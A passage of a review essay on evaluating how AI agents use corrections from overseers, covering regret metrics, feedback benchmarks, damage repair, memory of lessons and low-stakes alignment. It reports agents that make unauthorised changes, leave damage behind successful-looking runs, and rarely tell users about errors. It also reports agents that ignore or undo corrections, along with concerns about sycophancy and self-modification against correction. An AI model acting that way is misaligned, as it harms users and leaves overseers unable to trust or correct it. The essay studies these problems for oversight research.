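| Failed attempts per problem | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Gain without feedback (points) | 9.4 | 27.1 |
| Gain with best teacher (points) | 17.8 | 35.2 |
| Feedback-specific gain (points) | 8.4 | 8.1 |

The third row shows each model's regret against a comparator that never fails, calculated from the published area under the curve. Gemma4-31B has the lower regret even though it starts worse.

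On the problems in the last row, Gemma4-31B recovers better mostly because it is better at retrying, and the best teacher adds about eight points for each model. The results for mathematics and the language puzzles give more support to the claim that the two models differ in their use of feedback. Gemma4-31B's feedback-specific gains were 7.5 points in mathematics and 14.0 in the language puzzles, compared with 0.7 and 7.7 for GPT-OSS-120B.

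The paper also found that the student's identity explains roughly 80% to 96% of the variation in gains between student-teacher pairs, while the teacher's identity explains at most 13%. But these gains include any improvement from retrying, so a student that retries well counts as one that learns well. For a given student, the best teacher still led to 9 to 16 points more than the worst, depending on the task set.

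### What the correction has to tell the agent

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent models in these experiments, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro. They compared five independent attempts with five successive attempts that had feedback between them. One of their task sets, from the CLBench benchmark, asks a model to follow many specific requirements, such as 18 for reviewing a podcast. The researchers took the requirements that a first attempt had failed and measured how many the best later attempt met.

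| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired, five models (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5 | 37.2 |
| Notice of failure | 34.4 | 36.9 |
| Criticism from a model that had not seen the grading criteria | 36.8 | 26.0 |
| Criticism from a model that had seen them | 73.8 | 77.1 |

Fluent criticism from an uninformed critic helped no more than another independent try. Criticism from an informed critic doubled the repair rate, even when Opus 4.7 criticized its own work. The information in the criticism therefore mattered more than having a stronger model write it.

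Learning only that it failed can be enough for an agent that can work out the rest. On one set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 35.8% in five independent attempts, 61.7% when it learned only that its code had failed, and 97.5% when it saw up to two failed tests each time. Qwen3 Coder Flash solved 32.5%, 32.5% and 45.8% under the same three conditions. The failed tests came from the set used for grading, so they revealed part of what the code had to satisfy, but both models had this advantage. Small models in Verma's experiments could not use such details at all, but that result should not be extended to stronger models.

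Two narrower studies also found that the content of feedback matters. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) tested models on translating English requirements into formal logic. Four models were 9.6 to 26.5 points more accurate with specific corrections than with a message that the answer was incorrect and the model should try again. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), a model wrote text-matching patterns and had four turns to get each one right. It solved 27 of 30 tasks with diagnostic feedback, 8 with a generic request to correct itself and 7 when given only the errors.

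*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) found an even larger contrast on 1,000 problems in fields including law, mathematics and the humanities. A checklist of about ten items defined a good answer to each problem. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 1.8 points over five turns. When Claude Opus 4.1 was told which items it had missed, its score rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. The feedback came from the same checklist as the grades, so the increase shows that the model could follow explicit requests, which is easier than finding an error from a hint.

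Yen and colleagues also tested whether agents' results without feedback predict which agents will use it. Across 26 combinations of model and task set, the gain from independent retries had almost no correlation with the gain from feedback (−0.08). This estimate is rough because eleven of the combinations showed no gain from retries, and a moderate correlation in either direction would also fit the data.

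The researchers simulated a developer who picks one of four models after trying them on ten programming tasks. Picking the model with the best score over five independent attempts gave the developer one that solved, on average, 70.8% of new tasks with feedback. Picking by the score over three attempts with feedback raised this to 96.8% and cost slightly less.

### Corrections from real users

Most of these corrections came from programs or other models. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took complaints from real conversations and asked models to revise the responses that had drawn the complaints, once with the complaint and once without. Each model got one revision either way, so the revision without the complaint is a baseline for simply trying again.

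| Model and data | Issue resolved without feedback (%) | With feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26 | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7 | 77.9 |

The researchers planted errors by altering good responses, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account. This let them be more confident about what counted as a fix. An AI judge decided whether each issue was resolved. Human reviewers agreed with the judge well on the planted errors but only slightly better than chance on the real complaints, so the figures in the first two rows are approximate.

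In a smaller test with planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how much the feedback revealed. Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% of errors without feedback, 59.5% when told there was a problem, 65.9% when told what the problem was, and 80.8% when told how to fix it. This order matches the theory that more informative feedback makes learning easier, but the test allowed only one revision, so it could not measure how many mistakes each level of feedback would prevent.

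They also found that a general quality score can miss a correction that worked. From the real conversations, they selected cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, then asked an AI judge which revision was better overall. The judge chose the fixed version in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. Revisions without feedback contained more style changes, which seem to have swayed the judge. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the specific fault was fixed.

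The researchers excluded complaints that reflected one user's preferences, such as a request for a vegan recipe. Overseers often give corrections of that kind, and an agent can't guess them by retrying, so these figures could understate the benefit for an overseer.

### When good feedback is not enough

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to give models nearly perfect feedback and see what still went wrong. Three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had up to ten attempts at each problem. After each failure, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and, for some task sets, a full solution, explained the error. Software masked the final answer if the explanation gave it away.

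Good feedback helped a lot. On AIME, the mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with it, 26.7 points higher than when told only that its answer was wrong. But progress usually slowed after two to four rounds, and every model fell short of its target accuracy, the score it would have reached by following all the sound feedback. The best models remained 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on a set of graduate-level science questions.

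Another AI model classified the Claude models' remaining errors on four task sets. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to the Claude models' failure to incorporate clear and accurate feedback, and human checkers agreed with its labels 96% of the time. The highest percentages are based on very few problems, since a year's AIME has only 30.

Some of the failures look like stubbornness. Questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, have four options, so an agent that crossed off one wrong option per attempt would be right by the fourth. The models often kept returning to the same one or two options instead. Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations:

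- Models that were more confident in their first answers did not improve less.
- Familiar subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, were not consistently harder to correct.
- Problems that needed more steps of reasoning were not clearly more resistant.
- Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone were not to blame.

Making the output gradually more random barely helped. Adding a filter that discarded answers the model had already tried helped more, but still left a gap. The cause remains unknown.

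"Feedback resistance" covers two problems that an overseer would want to distinguish. A model may disregard a correction, or it may accept the correction and still be unable to do the mathematics. This could explain why models did so much better with the checklists of Lee and colleagues, which named the missing content. Some corrections were also disputable. In one example, a model kept answering that wheat began the Green Revolution, while the feedback steered it towards another crop without naming it. Many histories give wheat that role, so the model had some reason to keep its answer.

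Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 are far behind the models of late 2026, so we can't infer much about current agents from the size of these gaps. But more recent models still ignore some corrections. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions by other models. It labeled 44% as dealing with all of the feedback, 34% with some of it and 22% with none. These labels may be wrong in places because a model produced them, although a second model agreed with 80% of a sample.

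In one case, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs with instructions to decline other topics. A user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. It received feedback that it should have declined, but over five attempts it kept answering and changed only the side job it recommended. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt, and its fourth attempt passed.

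Weaker coding models sometimes resubmitted their previous attempt unchanged. This happened in 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions and 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's, but in none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's or Gemini 3 Flash's. Even a revision that addressed all the feedback could fail, because fixing one problem sometimes violated a requirement that the previous attempt had met.

### Training models to take corrections

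Developers can train models to use corrections better. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) began by testing GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on hard problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. A teacher model with privileged information, such as the solution or hidden test results, gave hints after each wrong answer. A check for leaks found that the teacher seemed to have revealed the solution in only 0.3% of cases.

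All the models solved more problems over successive turns but left many unsolved. GPT-5 improved more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on a mathematics set where the two started with almost the same score. The published curves don't include a baseline where models retry without hints, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5's advantage came from using the hints. As of late 2026, both models are more than a year old.

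The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on corrective dialogues about mathematics. The student received a reward for reaching the right answer within the allowed turns, so the training favoured any use of the hints that led to that answer. The teacher could be the same model as the student because its advantage came from the privileged information. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy to answer mathematics problems in a single turn. They tested all the versions with a teacher in subjects outside the training.

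| Task set | Original (%) | Single-turn training (%) | Training on corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The single-turn version serves as a control, showing that extra mathematics practice did not produce the improvement. Results for a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, are more direct evidence that the models learned to use corrections. On mathematics, both kinds of training raised its first-turn accuracy about equally, but the version trained on corrections did better on later turns, and its lead grew with every turn.

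Klissarov and colleagues describe the change as greater "in-context plasticity", meaning that the model changes its answer more readily in response to new information. In their examples, the original Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated a wrong formula after precise hints, while the trained version used the hints in a new answer. They chose these examples by hand, so it is unclear how common the change was. The trained model also improved by about five points on average across ten interactive tasks without a teacher, such as mazes and word games, although it got slightly worse at editing code and at one word game.

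They raise the concern that the same training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. Their set-up gives some reason to worry, because the teacher spoke only after a wrong answer. The student therefore never earned a reward for defending a right answer against a mistaken correction, and they did not test how the student would respond to a mistaken correction.

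### What the timing adds

Regret also reflects when an agent takes up a correction. In Yen and colleagues' podcast-style tasks, two models had similar final scores but reached them differently. The table shows how many of 30 tasks each model had solved within a given number of attempts, and its total failed attempts.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 119 |
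| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 124 |

GPT-5.2 has the better final score, but Gemini 3 Flash has the lower regret because it made most of its progress right after the first correction. An overseer with time for only one correction per task would prefer Gemini 3 Flash. The difference in totals is small, and the two models received feedback in different styles from different arrangements of critics, so the comparison is not fair.

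Early progress does not prove that an agent is using the feedback. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiments, the second attempt brought 31% to 58% of the total gain, and the first five attempts brought 71% to 87%. But Verma's small models also made about half their gains within two retries, and test results did not measurably help them. Agents tend to solve easy tasks first in any series of attempts, whether or not anyone corrects them.

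Low regret alone doesn't show that an agent uses corrections either, since an agent that gets 95% of its first attempts right will have little regret even if it ignores every correction. An evaluator has to record the whole path in the retry baseline too, because the baseline's regret minus the regret with corrections is the number of mistakes that the corrections prevented. Cupiał and colleagues report only the gains and final scores for their retry baseline, so readers can't calculate this number from the published tables. Their runs also end as soon as the student gets the problem right, so they don't show whether the student repeats the mistake on the next problem.

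## Does a correction last, and is the damage repaired?

Agents send messages, change records and move money, so their errors can leave damage to repair, unlike a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. If an agent charges a customer twice while renewing a subscription and the overseer points this out, the agent should stop charging twice, refund the extra payment, finish the renewal, and avoid the same error with other customers later. A success score based only on whether the customer has a subscription would measure the renewal, but not the refund or whether the agent repeats the error.

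Regret can cover all four, but only with a suitable loss and horizon:

| What the agent should do | When regret counts a failure to do it |
|---|---|
| Stop making the error | Every wrong attempt has a loss |
| Undo the error's effects | Damage has a loss for as long as it stands |
| Finish the task | An unfinished task has a loss |
| Not repeat the error later | The horizon includes later tasks in which the error could return |

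An evaluator who gives each wrong attempt a loss of 1 and stops at the first success measures only how many attempts the agent needed to succeed.

### Taking over after an error

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, tested whether agents can repair an error that has already taken effect. They started from 4,568 attempts by ten open-weight models at three kinds of simulated task: customer service for telecom and banking, scripted requests that change application data, and jobs across personal apps from the AppWorld benchmark. They replayed the attempts, looked for changes that did not match the reference solution, and selected 129 errors. In one, the agent had turned on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the system had reported success. For each error, they saved a checkpoint of the conversation and the software's state just after the error.

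Twelve models then took over from these checkpoints, each with four levels of help:

- none;
- a notice that an earlier action was a mistake;
- the notice and the location of the mistaken action;
- a repair plan, which described the damage, gave a tested way to undo it if there was one, and said when to involve the user.

The ten open-weight models ran on all 129 checkpoints and two OpenAI models ran on the 75 outside AppWorld, which produced 5,760 continuations in total. A model had to correct the error, leave protected data intact and finish the task for a complete recovery. In customer service, it also had to tell the user about the error, follow company policy and make no false claims. The table gives percentages of runs.

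| Help | All models: error corrected | All models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 21 | 16 |
| Notice | 2 | 2 | 21 | 15 |
| Location | 2 | 2 | 27 | 16 |
| Repair plan | 11 | 5 | 43 | 27 |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best model both without help and with a plan. Knowing the location of the error made almost no difference for most of the others. The location is far more useful in Xu and colleagues' puzzle, but here a model that knows which action was wrong still has to work out what the action changed and how to reverse it.

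Agents often corrected the error or finished the task, but not both. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 customer-service errors but completed no recoveries, because it never fulfilled the user's request. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the task's own success test left the original error in place. In some of those 40, a duplicate payment remained at the end.

An overseer who doesn't know about an error cannot arrange a repair. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its customer-service runs. No other model did so in more than 6% of its runs, even after a notice that an error existed.

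The best agents of late 2026 might do better than these figures, because GPT-6.1-sol ran at a low reasoning setting and the tests did not include the strongest current models. Most models also inherited another model's error, and they might treat their own errors differently.

### Damage behind a success

Successful runs can also leave damage even when they weren't selected for containing an earlier error. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket while replying to a customer. Most of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. The benchmark counts the goal as met on ambiguous tasks whatever the agent does, so the 4.1% rate on the other tasks is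 a fairer estimate of how often real successes leave damage.

Retrying an action can do damage. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) cut the connection after a tool had carried out an action but before the agent received confirmation. Software that simply repeated the call duplicated its effect in 53% of trials. The two small Llama models they tested completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong, but on the tasks they could do, they recovered from only 46.7% of the faults, averaged over three recovery methods. A retry baseline is therefore harmless in mathematics but may do damage in a payment system.

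An agent that repairs only some of its errors may still fail the task. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents on websites and desktop computers recover from their own errors without help. Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, but 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, about the same as when they recovered from none (20.6%).

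### Fixable errors and the comparator

A failure to repair an error says little about an agent if no repair was possible. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues therefore sorted the 129 errors by what they could establish:

- For 57, they found a sequence of permitted actions that corrected the error, and confirmed it by running it from the checkpoint.
- For 15, the software's code showed that no available action could do so.
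- For the other 57, they could show neither.

In one of the impossible cases, a user asked an agent to add a share to a watchlist, and the agent placed a buy order instead. The trading software could cancel the order but not delete it, so the order book could never return to its original state. An overseer might well accept a cancelled order, but the benchmark's definition of a correction requires restoring the original state.

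This sorting makes the best model look better. GPT-6.1-sol made 20 complete recoveries with a plan, which is 27% of its 75 checkpoints but 54% of the 37 with a known fix. No model corrected an error from the impossible group. Every model also failed to correct 12 of the 57 errors with a known fix, and those are clear failures to find a repair that exists. However, a known fix for the error does not guarantee that the whole task can still succeed. In customer service, the researchers had shown a way to recover completely from only 4 of the 18 fixable errors.

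Regret depends on the same question, because an evaluator has to decide whether the comparator inherits the damage. The usual formula takes the loss on each attempt as given and asks what the comparator would have lost on that attempt. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this is inadequate when earlier actions change later losses. Their alternative, policy regret, gives the comparator the losses that would have followed from its own actions:

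$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x_1,\ldots,x_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u,\ldots,u)$$

Suppose an agent makes a wrong payment on the first of ten days and never reverses it, and the missing money costs the firm 1 each day. The agent's total loss is 10. Its regret depends on who the comparator is:

| Comparator | Regret if the payment is reversible | Regret if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret: a worker who pays correctly but starts each day with the agent's damage and does not repair it | 1 | 1 |
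| Policy regret: a worker who never makes the wrong payment | 10 | 10 |
| A worker who takes over after day 1 and reverses the payment if possible | 9 | 0 |

Ordinary regret counts the mistake but not the nine days of damage that follow. Policy regret measures the total loss from using the agent instead of a careful worker. The third comparator isolates the agent's failure to repair the damage, but the evaluator has to know which errors are fixable.

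Policy regret is also harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues proved that if losses may depend on the whole history of actions, no bandit algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the number of rounds. One early choice can then raise the loss in every later round, as an unrepaired error does. If losses depend only on a fixed number of recent actions, their method can convert any bandit algorithm with a sublinear regret bound into one with sublinear policy regret.

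### Corrections that come undone

Agents sometimes reverse a correction within the same session. With repair plans, models corrected the error at some point in 168 of Dokme and colleagues' runs, but later undid the correction in 18 of them. In a separate test, the researchers' software made the correction and added it to the conversation before the model took over. The models still undid it in 20 of 180 runs. They had the text of the correction throughout, so forgetting between sessions cannot explain these reversals.

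An agent can also break something else while fixing what the overseer pointed out. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 20 long programming tasks with two sets of tests. One set checks the new requirements, and the other checks that the features that worked at the start still do. The agents had three rounds, with test results after each. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which all the old features still worked.

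| Model | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 85 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95 | 90 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 95 | 100 |

The agents continued to meet more of the new requirements in the third round, so a score based on those alone would have shown only progress. But each change in the table is a single task, so the results show that an extra round of correction can break working features, but not that it usually does.

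### The same mistake in a later session

Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, tested saving lessons in a model's weights so that they outlast a session. In their method, Self-Direction, an agent that fails a task reflects on what went wrong and writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour. It then trains an adapter on them, which is a small set of extra weights that software can load when the same or a similar task comes up. The original weights don't change.

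The researchers took 185 tasks that an agent based on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed and gave the agent each task three more times. They compared Self-Direction with simply retrying. Under both methods, the agent had up to two full tries per encounter. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Tasks solved | Retrying | Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|
| At the first encounter | 42 | 52 |
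| At the first two encounters | 22 | 40 |
| At all three encounters | 18 (9.7%) | 35 (18.9%) |

After one encounter, Self-Direction had repaired 52 tasks and retrying had repaired 42, a 24% lead. After three encounters, Self-Direction had nearly twice as many reliable solutions as retrying, so a test that ended at the first success would have missed most of its advantage. Even so, 17 of Self-Direction's 52 initial repairs failed at a later encounter, compared with 24 of the 42 from retrying.

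The benefit varied by type of task. On GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, Self-Direction solved 20 of 101 tasks at all three encounters, while retrying solved 7. On programming tasks in a terminal, the counts were 7 and 6 out of 44. These tests repeated identical tasks, so they can't show whether a lesson carries over to new ones. In a separate test, lessons from easy GAIA tasks raised accuracy on 86 harder, unseen tasks from 40.7% to 51.2%. Two tries without a lesson reached 43%, so the lessons probably helped on new tasks too.

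Evidence about lessons saved as text is mixed. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed an agent that received new lessons during a run of 500 tasks. The agent failed 142 tasks, and 115 of these failures resembled at least one later failure. Software matched the failures using written descriptions of the errors, so some matched failures may have had different causes.

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) reports the opposite result. After developers added a rule for each of nine kinds of coding error, none of the errors came back in 74 later exposures. But the exposure counts, from 6 to 10 per error, follow the order in which the rules were added. The 74 exposures therefore seem to come from about ten sessions, counted again for each rule, and some sessions may have offered no chance to make a given error. The study also had no control group without the rules.

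Agents may get better at repairing a type of mistake while still making it. Duan and colleagues paired each error from which an agent had recovered with every later error in the same run. In 200 of 613 pairs, the two errors were of the same type. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of those pairs, compared with 47.5% of the pairs with different types. Experience may have helped, but the same-type pairs include only types of error that the agent had already fixed once. Either way, an agent that keeps making and fixing the same error can finish all its tasks while repeatedly taking up its overseer's time.

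### Correcting what an agent has saved

Saved notes can preserve errors as well as lessons. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied personal agents that write notes for later sessions. In a first chat, a user makes a doubtful claim, for example that people should never throw away belongings. In a second chat, the agent has only its notes to answer related questions, such as how a client should start clearing a cluttered room.

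Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, the later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The agents chose what to save, so the two groups could differ in other ways. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when the researchers compared runs of the same task.

They then tried three kinds of correction between the chats, using one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows the percentage of later answers on the same subject that still relied on the claim.

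| Correction, over two turns | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 37.9 |
| The user takes back the claim in conversation | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| The agent must treat all its notes as unverified | 27.8 | 29.4 |

A retraction in conversation can affect the second chat only if the agent writes it down, which may be why it helped least. Distrusting every note worked best, but it could weaken an overseer's earlier, valid corrections, and Mao and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

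After the agent was asked over two turns to change its notes, about three quarters of the saved claims were still there, though its later answers relied on them less. The experiment included only one later chat, so it could not show whether the remaining claims would resurface. To know whether a correction has reached an agent's memory, an overseer needs to read the notes as well as the next answer.

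Whether an agent passes a task is a poor guide to whether a saved memory helped it. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), coding agents failed 89 of the 383 tasks on which a saved memory had helped them, and passed 5 of the 16 on which one had misled them.

### Scoring what happens after the first success

An evaluator has to keep testing after the first right answer to count relapses and lasting damage. Suppose agents C and D each prepare ten invoices that depend on the same rule, and an overseer corrects every mistake. C gets the first two wrong and reissues each one as soon as the overseer corrects it. D gets invoices 1, 4 and 7 wrong and never reissues them. The comparator makes no errors, and each wrong invoice left with a customer adds 0.1 to the agent's regret for every later attempt until the agent reissues it.

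| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Result on invoice 10 | right | right |
| Regret if the horizon stops at the first success | 2 | 1 |
| Regret from wrong attempts, all ten invoices | 2 | 3 |
| Charge for damage left standing | 0 | 1.8 |
| Total regret | 2 | 4.8 |
| Relapses | 0 | 2 |

D ranks higher over the short horizon because its first fix came sooner, but that fix did not last. Over the full horizon the ranking reverses, and the penalty for damage widens the gap. D's invoices remain uncorrected for nine, six and three later attempts, so its penalty is 18 × 0.1 = 1.8.

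How much to penalize damage is a judgement about the work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a scoring system in which an unrequested side effect, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, nearly always makes the agent fail on the final result. The side effect also lowers a separate score for the agent's process, by an amount that depends on its severity.

Relapses need a separate count because the total number of mistakes doesn't show their order. An agent that got only invoices 1, 2 and 3 wrong would have the same total as D, but its overseer could reasonably stop checking after a while, and D's could not. Duan and colleagues usefully count repeated failures before the first recovery as one error, and a failure that returns after recovery as a new one.

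The count should also include every relapse. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of simulated household robots, records two events if an agent twice reopens a drawer it should know is unusable. But it caps the score at one, so an agent that repeats the mistake ten times gets the same score as one that repeats it once.

Finally, the evaluator needs to report how many later tasks gave the agent a chance to relapse. An agent that relapses on one in ten such tasks still has a 35% chance of getting through ten of them without a relapse.

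## When does adding up mistakes measure what an overseer cares about?

A hundred errors that each add 1 to total regret count the same as one error that adds 100. This suits an overseer who can absorb any single error and correct the agent before many more follow, but not one for whom a single error could be a disaster that no amount of later good work makes up for.

### When no single decision matters much

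In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues for adding up mistakes. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about an AI system's average behaviour over a period much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain it. When the work changes, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts as its overseers keep training it on the cases that come up. If each mistake does little harm, the total harm done while the system adapts is small.

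Christiano's target is a total regret, measured against a system that does what its overseers want, of order

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, $k$ is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. The table gives the target for $\rho = 1$ and $k = 100$, ignoring constants.

| Decisions | Target for total regret | Share of the maximum total loss |
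|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

The target sets no effective limit on regret over the first 10,000 decisions. Lowering the limit to 10% of the maximum takes 10,000 rounds of retraining, which is about 14 months at one round an hour and 190 years at one a week. A system may learn much faster, since the target is only an upper limit. Putting each correction in the prompt before the next attempt would reduce the delay to 1, and the target would then be 1% of the maximum after 10,000 decisions. But models would have to use corrections in the prompt as reliably as the argument assumes they learn from training, and they often fail to use them.

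The loss from a decision includes its later consequences. Christiano defines it as the drop in the expected outcome, assuming every later decision is a good one. Suppose the best achievable outcome is worth 100. The system's first decision lowers what is still achievable to 97, its second lowers it to 96, and its third does no harm. The losses are 3, 1 and 0, which add up to the 4 points by which the outcome falls short of the best. Under this definition, damage counts only to the extent that good later decisions could not repair it.

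### What the low-stakes argument assumes

The argument requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. It also requires a good measure of loss. Christiano accepts that nobody can calculate the true losses, since some consequences appear only years later. He would settle for a system that does as well as the ideal one in expectation.

The √T rate has been proven only for a fixed comparator and convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck above the lowest point. Neural networks' losses aren't convex, but Christiano still expects a similar result, because any weakness in the training method should hold back the ideal system as much as the real one. He calls this argument heuristic and says that contrary experimental results would change his mind.

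Regret guarantees also assume a fixed rule for learning from feedback. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that an agent that can modify itself could make itself less sensitive to correction. Its mistakes might then continue at the same rate, even if each were small.

Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do enormous harm there if overseers didn't understand the steps and so didn't know which ones to correct.

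Readers of the post raised further objections in the comments:

- The training signal has to do all the generalising that the model no longer has to do. When a new kind of case arises, the overseers must already know how to judge it.
- Assuming fixed stakes might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice. Christiano says elsewhere in the comments that the assumption covers only the problem in the world, so a method that creates high stakes of its own gets no excuse.
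- The setting leaves out whether a model robustly pursues the goal its trainers chose, which may be the harder problem.

One reader later judged the low-stakes problem close to solved, though without a formal proof, and noted that many accounts of AI risk now depend on abrupt, irreversible change. The low-stakes argument does not cover such changes.

### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example of a mistake that no later learning can make up for. An agent has two actions, a and b. Action a earns a reward of 1 and lets the agent continue. Action b sends it to a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. In a second possible world, the actions are swapped, so an agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe first move.

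Kosoy calls the bad state a trap, meaning that once the agent enters it, regret grows in proportion to the length of the run. An agent that picks its first action at random has an even chance of losing nearly all the reward, so its expected regret is about 500 over 1,000 steps and 5,000 over 10,000. No algorithm can do well in both worlds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

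Traps are consistent with Christiano's argument. In a world with a trap, the largest loss from a single decision is about as large as the value of the whole run, so $\rho$ is about $T$ and his target exceeds the greatest possible loss. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether an agent's work contains traps.

The usual regret bounds for bandits avoid the problem by assuming that the loss from each attempt is limited and that every attempt starts afresh. Under these assumptions, an algorithm can try every option without lasting harm. Kosoy notes that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually fall into every trap they encounter.

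### Equal sums and unequal danger

Even if an evaluator knows the risk of every action, adding up the risks can give a misleading total. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose payoff on each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, assuming that none has happened yet. By catastrophe they mean any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error upwards. The agent's chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these payoffs. Multiplicative regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

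$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the situation on step $t$, $y_t$ is the agent's action, $\pi^m(x_t)$ is what the mentor would do, and $\mu_t$ gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Suppose two agents each take 100 steps, and a mentor could do the same work with no risk. Agent E has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe on each step. Agent F is safe on 99 steps and certain to cause a catastrophe on the other.

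| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Additive regret | 100 × 0.01 = 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no catastrophe | 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% | 0% |
| Multiplicative regret | 0.63 | 1 |

A small sum is still informative, because the overall chance of catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of the chances on each step. An agent whose risks add up to 0.01 has at least a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, however the risks are distributed across the steps.

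The usual goal of sublinear regret is far too weak here, though. If total risk grows like √T, it reaches 100 after 10,000 steps. An agent with a 1% risk on each of those steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though its algorithm has sublinear regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore ask for subconstant regret, meaning that the total must approach zero as the planned run gets longer. Risk can only accumulate during a run, but the agent knows the run's length in advance and can keep the total lower in a longer run by being more careful on every step.

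### Delegating to an advisor

An agent that can learn only by trying things cannot escape the Heaven or Hell problem, so researchers have given it someone to ask. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act or hand the step to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. Kosoy's algorithm works like this:

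1. Keep a list of possible worlds, each with a description of how the advisor behaves in it, and a probability for each world.
2. At the start of each interval, pick a world at random according to these probabilities and plan as if it were the real one.
3. Before each action, check whether the advisor would ever take it in every world still on the list. If so, the action is safe, so take it.
4. Otherwise, delegate the step.
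5. Update the probabilities after every step, and delete worlds that have become very unlikely.

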